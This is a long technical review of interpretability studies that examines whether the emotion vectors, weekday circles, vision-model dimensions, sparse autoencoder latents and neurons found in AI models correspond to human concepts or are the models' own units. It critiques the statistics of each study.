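Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. In 1980 the psychologist James Russell proposed that emotions lie on a circle, the circumplex, with these two dimensions as its axes. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, serenity is pleasant and low, anger is unpleasant and high, and gloom is unpleasant and low. Russell later used the two dimensions to describe "core affect", a continuous feeling that isn't yet an emotion. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and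 colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pleasant, activated state that becomes surprise or excitement once someone attributes it to an unexpected gift.

Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions treats anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise as separate kinds of state. According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, people construct each instance of anger from bodily feelings, the situation and concepts they learned from their culture. On this view, two instances can have little in common, and a word like "anger" does not name a single kind of state.

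Theories of affect such as the circumplex describe what people feel, while a model's emotion vectors come from words and stories about feelings. The theories make predictions about the vectors only if we assume that people's concepts of emotions are organised much as the emotions are. Under that assumption, the circumplex predicts that two principal components will dominate the vectors. If the emotions were spread evenly around the circle, these components would have equal variance, and PCA could return any pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane. PCA can single out valence and arousal only if the emotions vary more along one than along the other.

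If there were six basic emotions, all equally different from each other, their vectors would have five principal components, each with 20% of the variance. Ekman's theory doesn't require them to be equally different, but it suggests that other emotion words should cluster around a few centres. The theory of constructed emotion predicts the least about geometry, but it implies that an emotion word's neighbours should change with language and situation, and that a vector averaged over hundreds of stories may not describe any particular instance of anger.

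### The first two components

Sofroniew and colleagues extracted 171 emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaging over 1,200 stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The first principal component of these vectors accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones.

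Sofroniew and colleagues compared the components with human ratings that Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, which cover only 45 of the 171 emotions. The first component correlated at 0.81 with pleasure and the second at 0.66 with arousal. This is a stricter test than RSA because each component has to match a particular scale, and the PCA didn't use the ratings. But with only 45 words, the correlations are quite uncertain. The usual 95% interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.46 to 0.80. The two components also leave 59% of the variance unexplained, so the vectors contain much that isn't valence or arousal. The study didn't compare the vectors with Russell and Mehrabian's third dimension, dominance.

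Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the result particularly surprising. They thought a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might show similar structure, and they treated the match as a sanity check on the vectors.

### Whether arousal is an axis

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. Claude wrote 205,200 new stories to the same design, and Gemma processed them. At layer 31 of 46, the first component correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasure, and the second at 0.67 with human ratings of arousal. Each component was almost unrelated to the other scale, and none of 5,000 random shuffles of the ratings produced correlations as high.

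The arousal figure is slightly higher than the original 0.66, yet Hollowell counts only valence as replicated. Valence stayed on the first component throughout the later layers. Arousal's correlation with the second component was 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and became steady only from layer 27. The correlation also depended on the choice of emotions. When Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, arousal was no longer on the second component about two-thirds of the time, and the median correlation fell to 0.43.

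A correlation of 0.67 gives little support to the claim that arousal is one of Gemma's own axes, because the second and third components explained similar shares of the variance (13.4% and 11.6%) and can easily mix. At layer 26, the second component alone had an absolute correlation of 0.41 with arousal, while the best combination of the two reached 0.71. Gemma's vectors therefore support the readout claim for arousal. Both conclusions probably hold for Claude too, in which arousal also shifted between the second and third components from layer to layer.

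Sun and colleagues found the same asymmetry with 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. The best single component correlated at 0.89 with valence but only 0.54 with arousal, while a weighted sum of several components reached 0.97 and 0.87. However, the valence and arousal ratings came from Llama itself. The researchers asked it how pleasant and how activated each emotion was, then fitted the two axes to its answers. A good fit shows that the model's answers are consistent with its activations, but both could still differ from people's judgments.

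Sun and colleagues compared the axes with human ratings in two ways. Refitting the axes to human ratings gave similar directions, with cosines above 0.90 for valence and above 0.65 for arousal. They also compared the positions of 44,728 English words on the axes with human ratings of those words, and the best correlations were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the low arousal correlation to the lack of context in isolated words, since arousal depends on context. That can't be the whole explanation, because people had rated isolated words too. The arousal axis seems to describe the 27 emotions it was fitted to much better than words in general.

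The stories used to extract the vectors also affect the results. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and had each model process stories written by both. At the best layers, the first component correlated with human valence at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. Across layers, the correlation with arousal peaked at no more than 0.21 in either model with Apertus's stories, but above 0.40 in both with Gemma's. A weak arousal axis may therefore be due more to bland stories than to a deficiency in the model.

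Even valence didn't always stay on one axis. In Gemma-4-E4B, its correlation with the first component collapsed partway through the network. RSA would not have detected this, because the overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changed.

### Inherited and built structure

Hollowell also tested the suspicion that simple embeddings would be enough. This meant building the 171 emotion vectors again from the same stories, but with only Gemma's static vectors, the initial token vectors that are the same in every sentence. Apart from small differences in how the stories are weighted, and before the step that removes directions found in neutral text, the vector for emotion e is then

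v_e = Σ_w (p_e(w) − p(w)) E(w)

where E(w) is the static vector of token w, p_e(w) is the token's share of the stories about e, and p(w) is its average share over all emotions.

The only information the formula takes from the stories is how often each token occurs, so word order, negation and who feels what make no difference. Any structure in these vectors must come from the stories' vocabulary and from the similarities between tokens that the model stored in its table during training. If the same structure appears at layer 31, the layers in between may only have passed it on. Those layers must have combined words to build any structure that appears at layer 31 but not in the static vectors.

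| | Static vectors | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and human valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and human arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Much of the emotion geometry was thus present before the network processed the stories, because stories about fear and stories about being scared use similar words. Repeated labels don't explain the similarity, since Claude had to describe each emotion without naming it, and Hollowell found no violations in a sample of 300. A match with human valence is therefore weak evidence about how the network organises concepts, because word counts and a lookup table can produce a good part of it.

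Hollowell concludes that the network has to build its own representation of arousal. This fits earlier work on static word vectors, in which valence was among the leading components and arousal wasn't. But the baseline measured arousal only on the second component. At layer 26, that component missed much of the arousal information that a combination of two components could recover, and the same could be true of the static vectors. The gap between valence and arousal also depends on the step that removes directions found in neutral text. Without that step, the static vectors gave 0.38 for valence and 0.28 for arousal. A better comparison would fit a linear readout of arousal to some emotions and test it on others, both in the static vectors and at layer 31.

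Negation is a clearer case of structure that the layers build. Sofroniew and colleagues compared people who said they were feeling an emotion with people who said they were not. The emotion word produced similar readings in both cases in early layers, but the reading for the negated version dropped almost to zero by the late layers. Adding static vectors could not produce this drop for every emotion, because "not" would contribute the same vector each time.

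### What the vectors respond to

The way the vectors cluster gives some support to the idea of basic emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the 171 emotions into ten groups, as did Hollowell. In Gemma, about a third of the emotions changed groups when the algorithm started from a different random state. The groups that stayed stable and best matched Claude's were joy, anger and fear, which are close to three of Ekman's six basic emotions. Surprise formed a much looser group, and disgust had no group of its own. This looks more like a continuous space with a few dense regions than like six separate kinds of emotion, although a region's density also depends on how many near-synonyms the researchers put in the list.

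Some distinctions between near-synonyms may have little significance. Hollowell found the 20 passages in ordinary documents that produced the highest readings on each vector. The lists for sixteen fear words had 320 places in total but contained only 72 different passages. The lists for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20. Most of these passages were about bodily signs such as a racing heart.

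Hollowell also reports that pairs of vectors with a high cosine tend to have high readings on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91 across all pairs, and interprets this as the geometry appearing in the model's behaviour on natural text. Much of it follows from algebra. If the activations x have covariance matrix Σ, the readings v_i·x and v_j·x have the correlation

v_iᵀΣv_j / √(v_iᵀΣv_i × v_jᵀΣv_j)

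This equals the cosine between v_i and v_j when the activations vary equally in all directions. Real activations vary unequally, so the result could have been lower, but a high value would be unsurprising even for vectors unrelated to emotion.

A readout can do well on held-out examples and still mislead on other text. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, including emotions the character was hiding. It was right on 39–83% of held-out dialogues, depending on the type of scenario, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. The held-out dialogues came from the same prompts as the training dialogues, so they could share the same quirks. To support the readout claim, the test examples should come from a different source than the training examples.

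### Steering preferences

People tend to choose activities that they expect to enjoy. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the emotion vectors have a similar role in Claude. They asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, like the ratings of chess players. Activities with high readings on the "blissful" vector tended to have high scores (r = 0.71), and those with high readings on the "hostile" vector tended to have low scores (r = −0.74).

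The researchers then added each of 35 emotion vectors to the activations for half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of these activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude were equally likely to choose either of two activities, the first change would raise its chance of choosing the steered one to about 77%, and the second would lower it to about 15%. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the vector's original correlation with preference.

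This is good evidence that something in the emotion vectors affects Claude's choices, as the use claim requires, but weaker evidence that 35 distinct emotion concepts do. If Claude's preferences depended only on a valence direction, any vector partly aligned with it would shift the scores, and the correlation of 0.85 could be just as high. A more specific test would steer with emotions that are about equally unpleasant but lead people to act differently. Steering with fear should make Claude avoid risks, and steering with anger should make it more willing to confront someone.

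### Faces and other languages

If the vectors represent emotion concepts and not just the vocabulary of stories, pictures should produce similar ones. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for Ekman's six emotions from three models that process both text and images. They used three sets of stories, two sets of photographs of faces, and computer-generated portraits and scenes. The first principal component accounted for 30–46% of the variance, more than the 20% expected if the six emotions were equally different from each other. It matched human valence fairly consistently, but how well the second component matched arousal varied by source. With only six emotions, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, so these matches are suggestive at best.

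The similarities between emotions depended more on the source of the examples than on the model. They typically correlated at 0.95 between two models given the same source, but at only 0.66 between two sources given to the same model. In one set of face photographs, disgust came out close to happiness. A researcher who used only that set might conclude that the models have a strange concept of disgust, although the photographs are the more likely cause.

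Within one model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15–0.31 with each other. Yet adding either vector to the activations for a photograph of a face had similar effects on which emotion the model named. Both results can hold because two vectors can each have a cosine of 0.5 with the direction that affects the answer but only 0.25 with each other, if they are otherwise unrelated. The shared part could be the emotion concept, and the rest could reflect stories or photographs. A low cosine between two such vectors therefore doesn't show that they represent different concepts.

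Barrett's theory suggests that emotion concepts should differ between languages. Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026), in *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, compared 200 emotion terms in each of English, Spanish, French and Mandarin in three models. Linguists had found that "frustration" is closer to anger in English than in Spanish or French, so they tested whether the models showed the same difference. In all three models, the nearest neighbours of "frustrated" included "angry", "annoyed" and "irritated". The nearest neighbours of the Spanish "frustrado" were mostly words for discouraged, distressed and desperate. The French word's neighbours were more mixed, with words for furious as well as depressed.

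This is better evidence than a general match on valence, because the models reproduced a difference that linguists had already described between groups of people. The evidence comes from only one word, although Ries and colleagues did a similar analysis for pride. Valence was again easier to recover than arousal in every language. For Spanish and French, the valence of a word's English translation was easier to recover than the valence of the word itself. The models may therefore represent Spanish and French emotions partly by English standards.

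### A circle or a V

More recent work in psychology often replaces Russell's circle with a V-shaped relationship between valence and arousal. Strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be high in arousal, while neutral states are low. A linear analysis can miss this relationship completely. For example, if three states have valences of −1, 0 and 1 and arousals of 1, 0 and 1, valence determines arousal exactly, but their correlation is zero.

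Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that emotions form a V shape in the activations of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They had the models classify the emotion in Reddit comments, then trained a classifier on the activations to distinguish each pair of emotions. They used the classifier's accuracy as the distance between the two emotions. In a two-dimensional map of these distances, neutral comments were near the bottom of the V, with positive and negative emotions along its arms. When they reduced the map to one dimension, following the curve preserved the neighbourhoods of the emotions clearly better than a straight line did. With two or more dimensions, following the curve made almost no difference, so Choi and Weber describe the space as almost Euclidean.

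Part of the curve could come from the distance measure. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so distances level off for very different items, which can bend a straight line into an arch. The main results also held with cosine distances, so this explanation is less likely. The selection of comments is a stronger concern, because the analysis used only those that the models had classified correctly, fewer than one in five, and these may be unusually clear or intense examples.

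Sun and colleagues instead report that the emotions form a circle. They measure circularity by dividing the emotions' average distance from the centre of a fitted circle by the standard deviation of those distances. The best layers scored 4.08 in Llama 3.1 8B, 3.13 in Qwen3-8B and 2.76 in Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2.83. Only Llama's score is clearly higher, and fitting the circle to the points inflates all three. The emotions spread over a plane, but the evidence that they form a ring is weak.

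The steering results fit the V better. Steering towards pleasantness raised the arousal of Llama's writing by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, almost as much as steering towards arousal did (0.50). Steering towards unpleasantness raised it by 0.22. This side effect is human-like, because people also rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones. It also means that, for arousal, the two axes aren't independent controls.

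### Concepts that lie on a circle

Valence is a direction even if the emotions lie on a curve, but the circle of weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B has no such direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days in calendar order around it. If Monday is day 0, day k lies at about

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62. A different direction would separate them, but the reading along any direction rises and falls as you go once around the circle, so no single direction can keep the days in order and also keep the last day next to the first.

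Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude, in their example, does split. To find irreducible features, they grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity and examined the subspace each group spans. The circle that represents the weekdays took several latents to describe, so a researcher who compared latents with human concepts one at a time would probably have missed it.

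They also tested whether the models use the circle, with questions such as which day is two days from Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the state to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole state with one from a question about the other day. This supports the claim that the models use the plane, but the plane has no meaningful axes of its own, because the direction towards Monday is no more special than one between Monday and Tuesday.

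Word statistics alone can produce such circles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives them from the observation that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. A small invented example shows why. Suppose each season occurs with itself 3 times, with its neighbours 2 times and with the opposite season once:

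| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With the overall average removed, this table has two equally strong leading components, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). They put winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), in order around a circle. A circular arrangement can therefore come from text, which also seems to be the source of much of valence.

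A circle also suggests that points between two days represent times between them, such as late Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, since "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time moved a day's position by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the model's internal state halfway to the next day changed the train time it predicted by at most about a minute. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

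Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the state towards the centre of the circle, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. Weekdays may be an easy case for this conclusion because they are separate words. Part of the step-like pattern also came from the tokens for the days themselves.

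Nobody seems to have run the same test on emotions, where it would matter more. Core affect is supposed to be continuous, so there should be real states between "calm" and "excited", even if English has no words for them. Sun and colleagues found that steering changed the average tone of 130 responses gradually, but an average can change gradually even if each response jumps from calm to excited at a different steering strength. Steering one response at a time and having people rate the results would show whether the model passes through the states in between.

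## Studies that ask which axes recur across models and people

Researchers looked for valence and arousal in models after psychologists had proposed them as axes. Other studies start without a list, extract axes from many systems and check which ones recur. Their reasoning is that an axis that corresponds to a real unit should survive changes to the random starting point, the dictionary size and the model, while an axis chosen only for convenience should not.

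Both parts of this argument have exceptions. An axis can recur because the systems have something else in common. Most vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, often with labels people wrote. Many transformers are trained with Adam, and Anthropic provisionally attributes the special coordinates of the residual stream to that algorithm. A researcher who analyses every system with the same method will also find that method's biases in all of them. Conversely, a real structure may have no preferred axes to recur. Every analysis of the weekday circle should find the same plane, but no pair of axes in that plane is better than another.

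### Dimensions from a model's own choices

The most direct way to compare a network with people is to give both the same task and analyse their answers in the same way. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, did this with VGG-16, an image classifier. For any three photographs, they computed the dot product of the network's penultimate-layer activations for each pair, took the pair with the highest value as the most similar, and counted the third photograph as the odd one out. They applied *VICE* to 20 million of these choices, which covered 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects, and to the 4.7 million human choices. They found 70 reproducible dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

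Two experts then judged what each dimension was about. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, such as being food, and only a few mixed meaning with appearance. The network had many more dimensions that were visual, such as being round or green, or that mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same visual bias.

Some of this difference could come from the set-up. People saw one photograph of each object and were told to focus on the object. The network's choices covered 13 photographs of each object, which can differ in colour, viewpoint and background, so its dimensions had more visual variation to capture.

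Meaning and appearance are also hard to separate in the human dimensions. The 66 names listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "wood-related or brown" and "tools or elongated". If most brown things in the photographs are wooden, we can't tell from people's choices whether they grouped by material or by colour. The dimension closest to danger is "weapon-related or danger-related". A model dimension that ranks guns above kettles could match it well even if wolves have a low value on it.

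Two dimensions can also have the same name without being the same. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that scored as high as possible on each of VGG-16's dimensions, and the pictures generally fitted the names people had given the dimensions. In a direct comparison, however, the network only approximated the human dimensions and was less consistent.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a model that also processes images. They applied SPoSE to the choices and obtained 66 dimensions for each model, many of them easy to name, such as "animal-related". The models' dimensions agreed strongly with the human ones and with activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places.

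A model trained mostly on text produced an "animal" dimension, which is some evidence that the dimension doesn't depend on vision. But the objects and the algorithm were the same for people and models, and SPoSE always fits a few non-negative dimensions. If a model's choices imply roughly the same similarities as people's choices, SPoSE should produce roughly the same dimensions for both, whatever axes either of them uses internally. The equal number of dimensions is weak evidence of shared structure, because it depends on the penalty and the amount of data. Both models are also old, and their answers don't necessarily reflect their activations.

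### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for recurring dimensions on a much larger scale. Their 162 models included convolutional networks and transformers, some of which had learned from labels, some from images alone and some from images with captions. For each model, they recorded the penultimate-layer activations for 22,248 photographs, 12 of each THINGS object, and calculated the similarity of every pair:

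S_ij = exp(−|z_i − z_j|² / 2σ²)

where z_i is the activation for photograph i, and σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. They then used the same kind of factorisation as in their tests on simulated data, S ≈ WWᵀ with no negative values (symmetric non-negative matrix factorisation), to find 50 dimensions per model. Each column of W is a dimension with one value per photograph, so researchers can compare dimensions from models with different numbers of units.

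To measure how widely models share a dimension, the researchers paired each model's 50 dimensions one to one with those of every other model, choosing the pairing with the highest total squared cosine. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine with its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for chance.

The correction is needed because columns without negative values overlap even if they are unrelated. Suppose we have four photographs, of a wolf, a bear, a teapot and a sofa. One model has the dimension (2, 1, 0, 0) and another has (1, 1, 0, 0). Their squared cosine is 3²/(5 × 2) = 0.9. Shuffling the photographs in one model gives an average squared cosine of 0.32. Rescaling so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 turns 0.9 into 0.85.

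Scores across the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the factorisation on the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached only 64% of what the method allows. Untrained networks scored close to 0, so the photographs and the algorithm don't produce shared dimensions by themselves.

The researchers asked people to label 1,059 representative dimensions after looking at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each. People found 78% of the least shared dimensions uninterpretable, but only 4% of the most shared ones. About 80% of the most shared dimensions reflected a type of object or another concept, alone or together with appearance. All 8,100 dimensions were constrained to be non-negative, yet many were uninterpretable, which is evidence against the suspicion that such dimensions look meaningful only because of the constraint.

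The choice of photographs may have favoured this result. THINGS contains objects that have English names, and the 12 photographs of each object give every model the same categories to find. In the most shared tenth of the dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between objects rather than between photographs of the same object, compared with about 29% in the least shared tenth.

The labels also describe only the top 0.3% of the photographs. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona warn in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) that two concepts can have the same top images but be uncorrelated over all the others. The universality score avoids this problem because it uses every photograph, but a label such as "animal" may not describe the photographs in the middle of a dimension's range.

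Kondapaneni and colleagues also use a looser definition of sharing, based on how well a weighted sum of one network's units predicts how strongly the other network's concept is present in each image. A concept can therefore count as shared even if it is an axis in one network and a blend of many units in the other. One-to-one matching is better suited to testing the axis claim, but it can miss a concept that one model represents with a single dimension and another with two.

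### What the shared dimensions have to do with people

Models with higher average universality also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. Some of this correlation could come from 25 of the models, which each learned a narrow task such as removing noise from images, because they had low universality and probably predicted people's choices badly too.

A comparison within each model avoids this problem. Mahner, Lam and colleagues split every model's dimensions into a more shared half and a more specific half. The shared half predicted 42% of people's choices and the specific half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. That puts the shared half a quarter of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling, and the specific half a tenth of the way. The difference is consistent, but both halves do far worse than dimensions fitted to human choices. The shared half also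 better predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects.

The result supports the claim that the subspace common to many models is more human-like than the rest, but it doesn't show that the shared axes are human axes. The predictions depend only on cosines, which stay the same if a model's 25 shared dimensions are rotated among themselves.

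The study also can't show that the shared dimensions are the models' own axes, because it starts from distances between activations and gets its axes entirely from the factorisation. A shared dimension means that part of the two models' similarity structure is the same and that the factorisation describes it the same way. Evidence about a model's own axes has to come from measures that compare the units themselves, such as soft matching.

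Dimensions that don't recur can still be important. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarities. The effect of removing a dimension was almost unrelated to how widely it was shared (a correlation of 0.01 across all dimensions). Keeping only the shared dimensions would therefore give a more human-like description of the model but lose much of its geometry. Even a non-recurring axis that is merely convenient can still describe something that distinguishes the model from others.

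The researchers conclude that no single design choice explains universality. Universality was unrelated to a model's size (r = 0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (r = −0.04), and didn't differ significantly between architectures. Some other comparisons were too small to support this conclusion. Among ten self-supervised models, for example, the type of training had a very large estimated effect that wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

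In one comparison, networks with the same architecture and training images had more shared dimensions when trained to classify objects or scenes than when trained on geometric tasks. Among four other networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, and those trained on many kinds of objects scored 0.102–0.106. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models mostly suit tasks that people find useful. The shared dimensions may therefore partly reflect what people chose to train the models on.

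The best evidence for a link with people comes from an experiment that further trained nine models to match human similarity judgements more closely. Universality rose in eight of them. If the training had no effect, universality would rise in at least eight of nine models about 2% of the time. Models trained on the same human judgements will become more like each other, so the result is most convincing where a retrained model moves closer to models without this training. Even then, training on human judgements may lead the models to group photographs by object, as most of the other models already do.

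### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Sparse autoencoders identify directions directly in a model's activation space, so rotating the space would rotate the directions too. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether the same model yields the same directions twice, which a table of similarities can't show.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same data in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors both had cosine similarities of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure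 was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the latents without a counterpart were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted which texts would activate it. An interpretable latent may therefore appear in one run but not another, so finding a latent that matches a human concept in one SAE isn't enough to show that the model uses that concept as a unit.

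Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and got a more encouraging result. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The figures are higher partly because the dictionary was smaller and the matching rule was more lenient, since it compared only decoder vectors.

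Removing the stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less than half as often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. In the vision models, by contrast, the dimensions that failed to recur mattered just as much as the others.

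Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights to test whether the algorithm creates recurrence by itself. Most of the stability disappeared, which is good evidence that the stable latents depend on what GPT-2 learned. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, so it is risky to rely on descriptions alone.

Even so, the share of stable latents depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity:

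| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the total | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps the 64 largest) | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable type reconstructs the activations least accurately. A researcher could therefore make more axes recur by choosing another algorithm, without learning anything new about the model.

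Unstable latents can also describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues invented a set of 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always recovered the other 80, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions describe the same plane about equally well, which would explain the difference. A concept like the weekday circle could therefore reappear as a plane in every run, even if none of its latents do.

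In GPT-2 too, the unstable latents of one SAE occupied much the same subspace as those of another. Substantial overlap would be expected by chance, because the subspace's effective size was about 60% of the full space, and a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of an average direction. The synthetic example shows that instability can come from ambiguous axes within a real subspace, but it doesn't show that all of the instability in GPT-2 arises this way.

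### Dictionaries of different sizes

The size of an SAE's dictionary can affect which concepts it separates. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents reduced the error, so they contained information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others increased the error because they duplicated existing latents, but they could replace those latents. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768.

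Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts that smaller ones keep apart. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the separate latents have a total activity of 2, while a single "blue square" latent of length one has an activity of √2 (about 1.41), so a penalty on total activity favours the combined latent.

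This is especially bad for the comparison with people, because colour and shape are a standard example of separable dimensions. The smaller SAE would match the human axes and the larger one wouldn't, although both describe the same activations. A mismatch between one dictionary and people could therefore mean only that the dictionary was the wrong size for that comparison. Researchers who try several sizes and report the best match need to choose the size on one set of items and test the match on another.

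To look for such combinations in real models, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a first one with 49,152 latents. The second had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. People would probably list most of these about Einstein, but would be unlikely to list the capital E. Overall, the second SAE explained 55% of the variance of the first one's directions. Many latents therefore have interpretable parts, but these parts are also SAE latents and are no more certain to be the model's units.

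### The case for neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems because researchers don't have to train an SAE to find them, so the set of neurons doesn't depend on an SAE's seed or size. Each neuron in an MLP layer computes one number from its input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream.

The case for using neurons as units grew much stronger in autumn 2026. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, after changing its architecture in ways that help deep layers learn. At least 99% of the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret,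 compared with almost none in the original's.

Cammarata stresses that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees this as a single idea that spreads to related cases. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a similar explanation for the neuron that had seemed to mix cats and cars, saying that both contain a V shape. It also reports a reply by Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch.

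If the V-shape explanation is right, the neuron is a sensible unit for the network, but it groups things that people keep in very different categories. Murphy and Medin's argument about similarity implies that a determined interpreter can find something in common among almost any set of inputs. A description should therefore have to predict new cases.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions in this way on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, since a description as vague as "American places" might do well for a neuron that responds to Colorado when most random passages mention neither. A harder test replaced strong activations with ones predicted from the description, and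 this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the neurons contribute, at least when the neurons fire strongly.

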